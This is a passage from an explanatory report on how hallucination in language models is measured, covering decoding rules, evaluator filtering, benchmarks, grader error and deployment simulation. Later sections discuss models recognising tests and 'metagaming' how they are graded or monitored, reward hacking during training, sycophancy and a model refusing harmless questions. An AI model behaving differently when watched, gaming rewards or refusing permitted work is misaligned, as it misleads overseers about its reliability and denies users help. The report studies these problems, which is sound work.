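The largest of these studies is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* by Roig (2026), who works for Kamiwaza AI. Roig tested 35 open models on questions about documents that a program had generated from a database, so the right answers were known in advance. Each model ran eight times at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. With the shortest documents, a model's overall accuracy typically differed by about 2 points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points.

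A temperature of 0 gave the best accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. For fabrication (giving details of things that the documents don't mention), one of the three higher temperatures was best in 53%. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would be best about 75% of the time, so the 53% doesn't support Roig's conclusion that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models. There is better evidence that, with long documents, models at temperature 0 were much more likely to get stuck repeating themselves, in the extreme case 48 times as often as at temperature 1.

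*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) found a much larger effect. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2, accuracy fell steadily in all five models, and some of the smaller ones lost over 60% of their accuracy. However, the paper used only questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding (the first column of the table above), so accuracy could only fall. The results show how often higher temperatures turn right answers into wrong ones, but not which temperature makes a model most truthful.

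Very high temperatures cause errors because they shift probability to the many wrong words in the vocabulary. Suppose the right word has a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1, and 10,000 wrong words share the remaining 10% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the right word's probability falls to 17%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 hardly helps, since it has to keep most of the 10,000 wrong words to reach 95%. Another rule, min-p, keeps only words with at least a set fraction of the top word's probability. If that fraction is a tenth, min-p discards all the wrong words in this example.

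*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports the same pattern. The researchers hid 16 facts in novels of up to a million tokens and asked for each one. At a temperature of 1, the share of facts retrieved was about the same with every decoding rule. At 1.5, with the longest texts, it was 73% to 78% with min-p and two similar rules, 59% with nucleus sampling and 48% with plain sampling.

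A decoding rule can also change how often a model answers at all. If "I don't know" has a probability of 40%, the truth 35% and a falsehood 25%, greedy decoding always abstains, while sampling gives a false answer a quarter of the time. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a model that searched a program's files for the ones a task required. Switching from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.9 raised the share of tasks on which it gave an answer from 21% to 72%. When it answered, it found 18% fewer of the right files, but across all tasks it still found almost three times as many. This is clearly an improvement for a search tool, but it might not be for medical advice, where a wrong answer can be far worse than none.

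### Decoding rules designed for factual accuracy

In 2022, Lee and colleagues proposed factual-nucleus sampling, a decoding rule designed to make models more factual. It reduces p with each word of a sentence and resets it at the start of the next. They reasoned that a random choice does more harm late in a sentence, where the facts tend to be, than at the start. If p begins at 0.9 and falls by 10% with each word, it is about 0.59 by the fifth. On the canal question, the model could still choose 1859 at that point, but two words later p would be below 0.5 and it could choose only 1869.

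The method reduces random errors while keeping more variety than greedy decoding. It can't correct a misconception to which the model assigns the highest probability. There is much less evidence about its performance on recent models than about DoLa's.

Chuang and colleagues introduced a decoding method called DoLa in 2023. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can compute word probabilities from each. DoLa divides each plausible word's probability at the last layer by its probability at an earlier one (*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, 2026). The idea is that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers, so a word whose probability rises a lot between the two layers is more likely to be true.

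| Year | Earlier layer | Last layer | Ratio | Probability under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 10% | 40% | 4 | 62% |
| 1859 | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 23% |
| 1875 | 15% | 15% | 1 | 15% |

In this invented example, greedy decoding from the last layer would give 1859, and DoLa would correct it. Unlike changing the temperature, DoLa can change which answer ranks highest.

DoLa improved the first Llama models, but *Steering off Course* (2025) found that its gains on other models were mostly not significant, and that Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B did slightly worse with it on some measures. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to start rising at the same layer, so comparing layers doesn't separate them. *PruneCD* (2025) adds that DoLa often picks a very early layer, whose output is too uninformative for a useful contrast.

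Two 2026 studies also found no meaningful gain from the method. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tried seven versions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and all scored 1 to 3 points below greedy decoding. That gap is only two to six of the 200 questions, and rewording the judge's instructions could move a score from 76% to 83% on identical answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 settings of this kind of method on answers that models gave with high confidence, and found no meaningful net gain. With Mistral-7B, for example, one setting corrected 22 of 200 errors but made 16 of 200 right answers wrong.

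### The evaluator as a filter

An evaluator can also be part of the decoding rule. In rejection sampling, the model samples answers until the evaluator accepts one, and the user sees only that answer.

Let p be the share of the model's answers to a question that are true, T the share of true answers that the evaluator accepts, and F the share of false answers that it accepts. A sample is true and accepted with probability pT, and false and accepted with probability (1 − p)F. The share of accepted answers that are true is therefore

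**pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).**

The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, because each new sample has the same chances as the last. The table uses an evaluator that accepts 90% of true answers and 10% of false ones.

| True answers before filtering (p) | True answers among those accepted | Average samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 79% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 32% | 7.1 |
| 1% | 8% | 9.3 |

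The filter multiplies the odds of a true answer by T/F, which is 9 here. When p is 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19, so most accepted answers are still false.

A filter needs a high T/F, while Youden's index, T − F, matters more for training. An evaluator with T = 0.3 and F = 0.01 has an index of only 0.29, compared with 0.8 for the evaluator in the table. But its T/F is 30 because it accepts so few false answers, and filtering with it raises the share of true answers from p = 5% to 61%. Filtering is slow, at about 41 samples per accepted answer, because the evaluator also rejects most true answers.

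Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (also known as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), tested how much such a filter can improve a weak model. They sampled programs from several models and filtered them with the original tests from two collections of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They then checked the accepted programs with much larger sets of tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were more often faulty, as the formula predicts when p is low. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote. Most of the effect came from programming problems whose original tests were poor.

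More attempts can lower the share of accepted answers that are true. Suppose half of the questions have p = 30% and half have p = 5%, with the evaluator from the table. After one attempt each, the evaluator has accepted answers to 24% of the questions, and 66% of those answers are true. If the model keeps trying until every question has an accepted answer, 56% are true, because most of the later acceptances are on the hard questions. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern, although the increase in faulty programs was much steeper for some models than for others.

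They also found that if a faulty program does four times as much harm as a working one does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. By Chow's rule, the same ratio means that a model should give an answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be true. The filter in the table falls just short of this threshold at p = 30%, so a developer should have the model abstain on such questions. The models are old, but the formula also applies to newer ones, with their own values of p, T and F.

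The best temperature also depends on how many samples the model may draw. Suppose that a perfect evaluator picks from ten samples and a better temperature makes true answers 50% more common. If the chance that a single sample is true rises from 10% to 15%, the chance of at least one true answer rises from 65% to 80%. If the single-sample chance rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, the chance of at least one true answer rises only from 1% to 1.5%. If the single-sample chance was already 60%, at least one of the ten answers was almost certain to be true anyway. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) calls this larger gain on questions of intermediate difficulty the Goldilocks sampling effect. The paper concludes that a developer can choose a temperature from the number of samples alone, without knowing how hard each question is.

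### Taking the best of n samples

Many evaluators give a score instead of a verdict, which makes best-of-n selection possible. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the evaluator's ROC curve to work out how accurate this selection can be. The curve plots T against F for every possible acceptance cutoff.

When n is large, only the very highest scores matter. If T and F both shrink to zero as the cutoff rises, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the value given by the formula above, with T/F replaced by the slope of the ROC curve at its strict end. Rejection sampling approaches the same limit as its cutoff rises. If the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as the cutoff loosens, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples.

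Results with a few samples are a poor guide to that limit, since they depend on a different part of the curve. Dorner and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B solve school maths problems and used two larger Qwen3 models as evaluators. The evaluators did equally well with few samples, but one did clearly better than the other with more.

The accuracy can even rise and then fall, which is over-optimisation. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are true. An evaluator gives 1 point to 90% of the true answers and 9% of the false ones. It gives 2 points to another 1% of the false answers, which contain an impressive invented citation, and 0 points to everything else. With ties broken at random, best-of-n gives these results:

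| n | True answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

A developer who stopped testing at n = 10 would see only improvement. With 1,000 samples, at least one almost always has an invented citation, and that sample is selected. Dorner and colleagues proved that when answers are simply right or wrong, this decline can happen only if the evaluator's ROC curve is not concave. Here, the evaluator accepts some false answers and no true ones at the strictest cutoff, so the curve starts flat and then rises.

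### Selection compared with training

Researchers often measure how far selection or training has moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. For best-of-n, the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the formula by replacing each score with its rank u, from 0 for the worst possible answer to 1 for the best. Ranks are spread evenly before selection, and the rank of the best of n samples has density nu^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(nu^(n−1)) under this density, which is log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n). It grows slowly with n, from 1.4 for ten samples to 5.9 for a thousand.

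Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model played the part of human judgement, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. The researchers then optimised answers against the small models and scored them with the large one. With d for the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the large model's scores:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
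- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The gains from best-of-n and reinforcement learning both rise and then fall. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the decline. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further for a similar gain, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

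Beirami and colleagues later showed that the divergence formula is only an upper bound. Its derivation assumes that no two samples tie, so it can be far too high when the model often repeats an answer. A model that always answers 1869 gives the same answer after best-of-100, so the true divergence is zero, while the formula gives 3.6. An evaluator that only accepts or rejects also produces ties. If it accepts 34% of answers, the divergence can't exceed log(1/0.34), or about 1.1, for any n. Dorner and colleagues' result also shows that over-optimisation isn't inevitable, since it depends on which answers get the highest scores.

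In theory, training against an evaluator can produce the same distribution of answers as using it to select among samples. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, the best policy under a KL penalty approaches rejection sampling as the penalty shrinks to zero. In an earlier example, a model gave the correct year, 1869, in 70% of samples, 1859 in 10% and other years in 20%, and the evaluator rejected only the other years. Rejection sampling keeps the seven-to-one ratio of 1869 to 1859, so 87.5% of accepted answers are true.

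Actual training doesn't have to keep that ratio, because it rewards both years equally. It can also make a rare error common, as happened when Egashira and colleagues rewarded any answer containing "python". A filter with the same flaw would pass such answers only as often as the original model wrote them.

A filter checks each new answer, so it needs an evaluator that works accurately on new questions. A trained model can answer without an evaluator, but what it learned in training has to generalize to those questions. If a programming task comes with tests, a developer can use both methods. If the evaluator is an answer key that covers only the training questions, it can't filter answers to new ones.

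### Consistency over repeated tries

Even a model with a fixed decoding rule can answer the same question differently each time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for current models. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, using each provider's default decoding settings.

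The five most consistent models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, they succeeded 86% of the time on average. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, they would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time, so the errors must be concentrated on certain questions. Single-try scores can also greatly understate differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on all 16, partly because it sometimes refused harmless questions.

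Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time. A less random decoding rule could mainly help with the second half, and only where the right answer is the model's most likely answer. It would do little for GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times.

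Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so these rates don't describe everyday use. In most of the wrong answers, the model misread an image rather than getting a fact about the world wrong. The researchers didn't vary the temperature, but they varied how much the models reasoned before answering. At the lowest reasoning setting tested, GPT-6.2 Astra passed all 16 tries on 74% of the groups, compared with 92% at the highest.

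## From test questions to real use

To estimate how often users get a false answer, a developer needs to test the model on the kind of questions users ask, not on an exam like Kelly and colleagues'. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, includes such an estimate.

### Errors in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI gave four models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them browse the web. A grading model, which could also search the web, picked out the factual claims in each answer and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI reported these results:

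| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 thinking and its predecessor, o3, both reason before they answer. GPT-5 thinking made about one error in every three answers on average, while o3 made slightly more than one per answer. GPT-5 thinking also made nearly as many correct claims per answer as o3, so its lower error rate didn't come just from saying less.

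To test the grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Still, a 25% disagreement rate is high next to an error rate of 4.5%. If the grader marks 4.5% of a random sample of claims as wrong, people would have to mark at least 20.5% as wrong to disagree with it that often. The sample OpenAI used for this check may have contained unusually many doubtful claims.

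An agreement rate also isn't enough to correct the 4.5%, because the correction formula given earlier requires the grader's two error rates. If the grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones, the actual share of false claims is 3.2% for GPT-5 thinking and 13.7% for o3. If it catches only half of the false claims and wrongly rejects 0.5% of true ones, the shares are 8.1% and 24.6%. GPT-5 thinking has a much lower share in both cases, provided the grader's error rates are the same for both models.

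OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 both to browse effectively and to make fewer errors from memory. The comparison with o3 reflects everything that changed between the two models, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from training against a truth evaluator.

### From typical prompts to flagged ones

OpenAI's later figures are not directly comparable with these. According to the news site AIgazine, the GPT-5.2 system card lists errors in 1.1% of GPT-5 thinking's claims, down from 4.5%, but major errors in 7.3% of its answers, up from 4.8%. Both sets of figures are for nominally the same model, so most of the change probably came from different prompts, a different grader or a different way of counting claims. GPT-5.2 thinking's rates in the same card were 0.8% and 5.8%.

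By July 2026, OpenAI was using a different kind of prompt, taken from conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it removed identifying details from these conversations and had the new models answer them. It reported how often answers contained any error and how often they repeated the specific error the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often.

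OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps both measures and reports substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than the true rates in production, so comparing them with the 4.5% from 2025 would not show that the models have become worse.

Choosing prompts in this way can also bias comparisons in favor of a new model. Suppose two models each answer 5% of conversations wrongly, and half of those conversations are the same for both. Users flag the older model's errors, and the developer tests both models on the flagged conversations. The older model gets them all wrong again, while the newer one gets half right. The two are equally truthful overall, but the test leaves out the conversations that only the newer model gets wrong. OpenAI describes the models whose answers were flagged only as "prior models",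 so it is hard to tell how much this affected its comparisons.

The flagged conversations also leave out errors that users didn't notice, like the subtle ones that remained after training on human approval in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" that measures something else. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test behind it, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them so that they would challenge the leading models. The models answer from memory, without search, and their instructions say that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts the answers into correct, partly correct, wrong and abstained, and

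**hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained).**

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, or about 49% of all the questions.

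The often-quoted hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), which also reports an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions. It had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had one of 50%.

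Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is at the other extreme, listed at 4% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of the test launched in October 2026. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a more precise 4.2% but describes it as the model's hallucination rate on factual questions, when it is the rate only on questions that the model didn't get right. If the model got at least 45% of the questions right, as Voss implies, it answered at most 2.3% of all the questions wrongly.

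The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two models' figures come from different sets of questions. This can explain little of the gap between 86% and 4%, because the rate is calculated only over questions a model doesn't get right, and nearly every model got the dropped questions right.

### How one model can score 5% and 80%

Suppose a model gives the answer when it knows it, and otherwise guesses wrongly 80% of the time and abstains 20% of the time. It gets 1,600 questions from users, most of which it can answer, and another 1,600 from a test filtered for difficulty.

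| | Users' questions | Difficult test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,500 | 640 |
| Wrong | 80 | 768 |
| Abstained | 20 | 192 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 5% | 48% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 5.1% | 54.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 80% |

The 5% and 80% rates in the users' column describe the same answers. Users can expect a wrong answer to 5% of the questions they ask now. The 80% rate describes what the model does when it doesn't know the answer, which matters more to someone who plans to ask harder questions.

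Real results can be just as far apart. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 thinking, without web access, got 55% right and had a hallucination rate of 40%. The 40% appears to be a share of all questions, since accuracy and hallucination rate add up to no more than 100% for any model in that comparison. The rate would be 42% as a share of the answers given, and 89% by Artificial Analysis' formula.

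Small models can score very well by that formula. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small can't know many specialised facts, so it presumably abstained on nearly every question.

Artificial Analysis' net score avoids this problem by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which is Chow's rule with a penalty of 1. A model that always abstained would score zero, which would still have ranked it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score in the current version, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of those it didn't answer correctly. A buyer who looked only at the hallucination rate would choose a much weaker model.

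### HalluHard

Users often ask follow-up questions, but SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience don't include any. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations. Each conversation opened with one of 950 prepared questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines or programming, and a language model then wrote two follow-ups as the user.

In the first three subjects, the model had to cite a source for its factual claims. A judge sampled five claims from each answer, fetched the sources, including PDFs, and checked whether each source existed and supported its claim. If either check failed, the claim counted as a hallucination. In programming, the whole answer counted as a hallucination if it used a package or function that doesn't exist, or tried to install such a package. The table shows averages over the four subjects.

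| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 64.8% | not tested |

These rates count a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, so they don't measure how often the models' statements were false. Unsupported content was a more common failure than a bad reference. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 thinking, but the share whose content the source didn't support fell only to 29.5% and 51.6%. The models were better at finding the right paper than at reporting what was in it, partly because they couldn't open PDFs from the search results.

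Search didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2 thinking did slightly worse with it on legal cases, as did Opus 4.5 on programming.

### Questions, tools and conversation length

GPT-5 thinking now has four very different figures:

| Test | Search | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | Yes | Claims with an error | 4.5% |
| SimpleQA | No | Questions answered wrongly | 40% |
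| HalluHard | No | Claims without proper support, or programming answers with invented code | 64.8% |
| AA-Omniscience | No | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 81% |

The choice of questions accounts for much of this spread. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have an error rate of around 1% on LongFact even without search, because its topics are well documented on the web. HalluHard deliberately uses less familiar material. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. They suggest that a model has often seen some trace of an obscure item, which makes it more likely to guess. A test made of invented items could therefore overstate how well a model handles questions it can't answer.

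Tools matter most when the answer is easy to look up. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 thinking reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA with search, compared with the 55% OpenAI reports without it. Search can also affect how much a new model seems to improve on an old one. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that called for search, but only 35% fewer on questions it answered from memory.

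In HalluHard, hallucination rates rose over the three turns of a conversation in the subjects that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later, so some of the rise comes from models relying on their own earlier mistakes. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function. The questions and the context both change as a conversation gets longer, and the results don't separate their effects.

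### Grader error

HalluHard's judge agreed with two human annotators' consensus on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The check covered only about 120 claims, which puts the margin of error on the judge's figure at around 6 points, so the judge may be nearly as reliable as a person. An older checker that reads only the snippets in search results agreed with the consensus on 81.8%.

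The same grader error distorts a low error rate more than a high one. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of good claims but catches every real error, a model that makes no errors appears to have an error rate of 5%, while a model with a true rate of 60% appears to have a rate of 62%. HalluHard's results can therefore be useful even with a mediocre grader, but measured rates near 1% in ordinary conversations are of little use unless the grader is very accurate.

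Short answers are easier to grade. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a more capable grading model in August, most models' scores on its overall index, which combines several tests, changed by less than a point. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of the answers in SimpleQA's answer key are wrong, which leaves little room for scores above 95.1%.

### Contamination and test recognition

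A model's test score is too high if the questions and answers were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose a model could answer 40% of a test's questions without having seen them, but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. It will get that fifth right, plus 40% of the rest, for a score of 52%. Someone who sees only the score can't tell that memorisation raised it.

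One way to check for memorisation is to publish some questions and keep the rest private, since models that had memorised the published ones would do better on those. Across the 86 models that Artificial Analysis compared, the net score averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.991. This is good evidence against widespread memorisation of the public questions, although the comparison wouldn't reveal a leak that affected both sets equally.

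A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It might have learned in training that certain kinds of prompt are graded, and might answer those more carefully than users' questions. Testing it on more questions of the same kind wouldn't expose this, because the model would recognise them too.

OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its account to stress that it measures only the metagaming a model writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering, so the measure misses a model that recognises a test without writing that it has. OpenAI also cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Those tests cover behaviour such as deception and respecting restrictions, and it isn't clear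 how much recognising a test affects ordinary factual accuracy.

### Sampling from live traffic

The most direct remedy is to test a model on real user conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader then labelled unwanted behaviour in the replacements. This method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, removes much of the mismatch between test and use that the shift term in the earlier inequality represents. Real conversations also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

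OpenAI also measured how realistic the simulation was by running it with GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with what GPT-5.5 had actually done. For deceptive and similar behaviour in ChatGPT, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 30 in 100,000 might be estimated as 20 or 45. For prohibited content, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

OpenAI's sample still excludes conversations with images or other media, and those from users who don't allow it to use their data. The new model writes only the last answer in each conversation, so any mistakes in the earlier answers are the old model's. The simulation therefore can't show a new model building on its own errors over several turns, as happened in HalluHard. Users' questions can also change between the sample and the release, and people may ask harder questions once they hear that the new model is better.

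Rare behaviour is especially hard to measure. OpenAI says its grader for fabricated facts has relatively low precision, meaning that many of the answers it flags contain no fabricated facts. Suppose 10 answers in 100,000 contain a fabricated fact. If the grader catches all 10 but also flags one in 10,000 of the other answers, it will flag about 20 answers, half of them wrongly.

Results on fixed test prompts can still predict relative changes in real use well. OpenAI measured GPT-5's sycophancy both on a fixed set of prompts and in early live trials. The main model's sycophancy score on the fixed prompts was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, and sycophancy in live conversations was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. In training, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward on conversations representative of real ones, which may be why the improvement carried over so well.

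### Reweighting

Outsiders can't sample a company's traffic, but they can adjust a test's results if they know roughly what people ask about. The adjusted error rate is

error rate in use = sum over subjects of (share of use × error rate on that subject).

HalluHard gives its four subjects equal weight, and with search Opus 4.5 does better than GPT-5.2 thinking, at 30.2% to 38.2%. But GPT-5.2 thinking's rate on programming was only 15.8%, compared with 29.0% for Opus 4.5. For a company whose staff spend 70% of their questions on programming and 10% on each other subject, the adjusted rates are 24.8% for GPT-5.2 thinking and 29.5% for Opus 4.5, so the order reverses. (HalluHard counts answers in programming and claims elsewhere, so the totals are only a rough guide.)

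Reweighting works only if the test questions on each subject resemble the ones users ask. It can't restore easy questions that the test's designers filtered out, and it amplifies sampling error when a common subject is rare in the test. If half of all use concerns medicine but only 10 test questions cover it, a model that gets all 10 right could still have an error rate as high as 26% on medicine, at 95% confidence, which would add 13 percentage points to its overall error rate.

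### Monitoring after release

Some failures appear only once millions of people use a model, so developers also watch for problems after release. They can collect users' complaints and run a grader over samples of conversations. If a model turns out badly, they can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, but some users will already have acted on false answers.

Complaints can fall even when a model makes as many errors as before. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, raters noticed a smaller share of the model's errors after its training than before. If users noticed errors at the same rates as those raters and reported every error they noticed, complaints would drop by 26% with no change in the number of errors, and the model would look more truthful to the developer.

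To tell these cases apart, someone has to carefully check a random sample of answers, including those that nobody complained about. This is slow on difficult subjects. Fan and colleagues' annotators, both postgraduate students, needed about 10 hours to check 10 answers to research questions. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers with no errors. Checking that many at the same pace would take about 3,000 hours for each new model.
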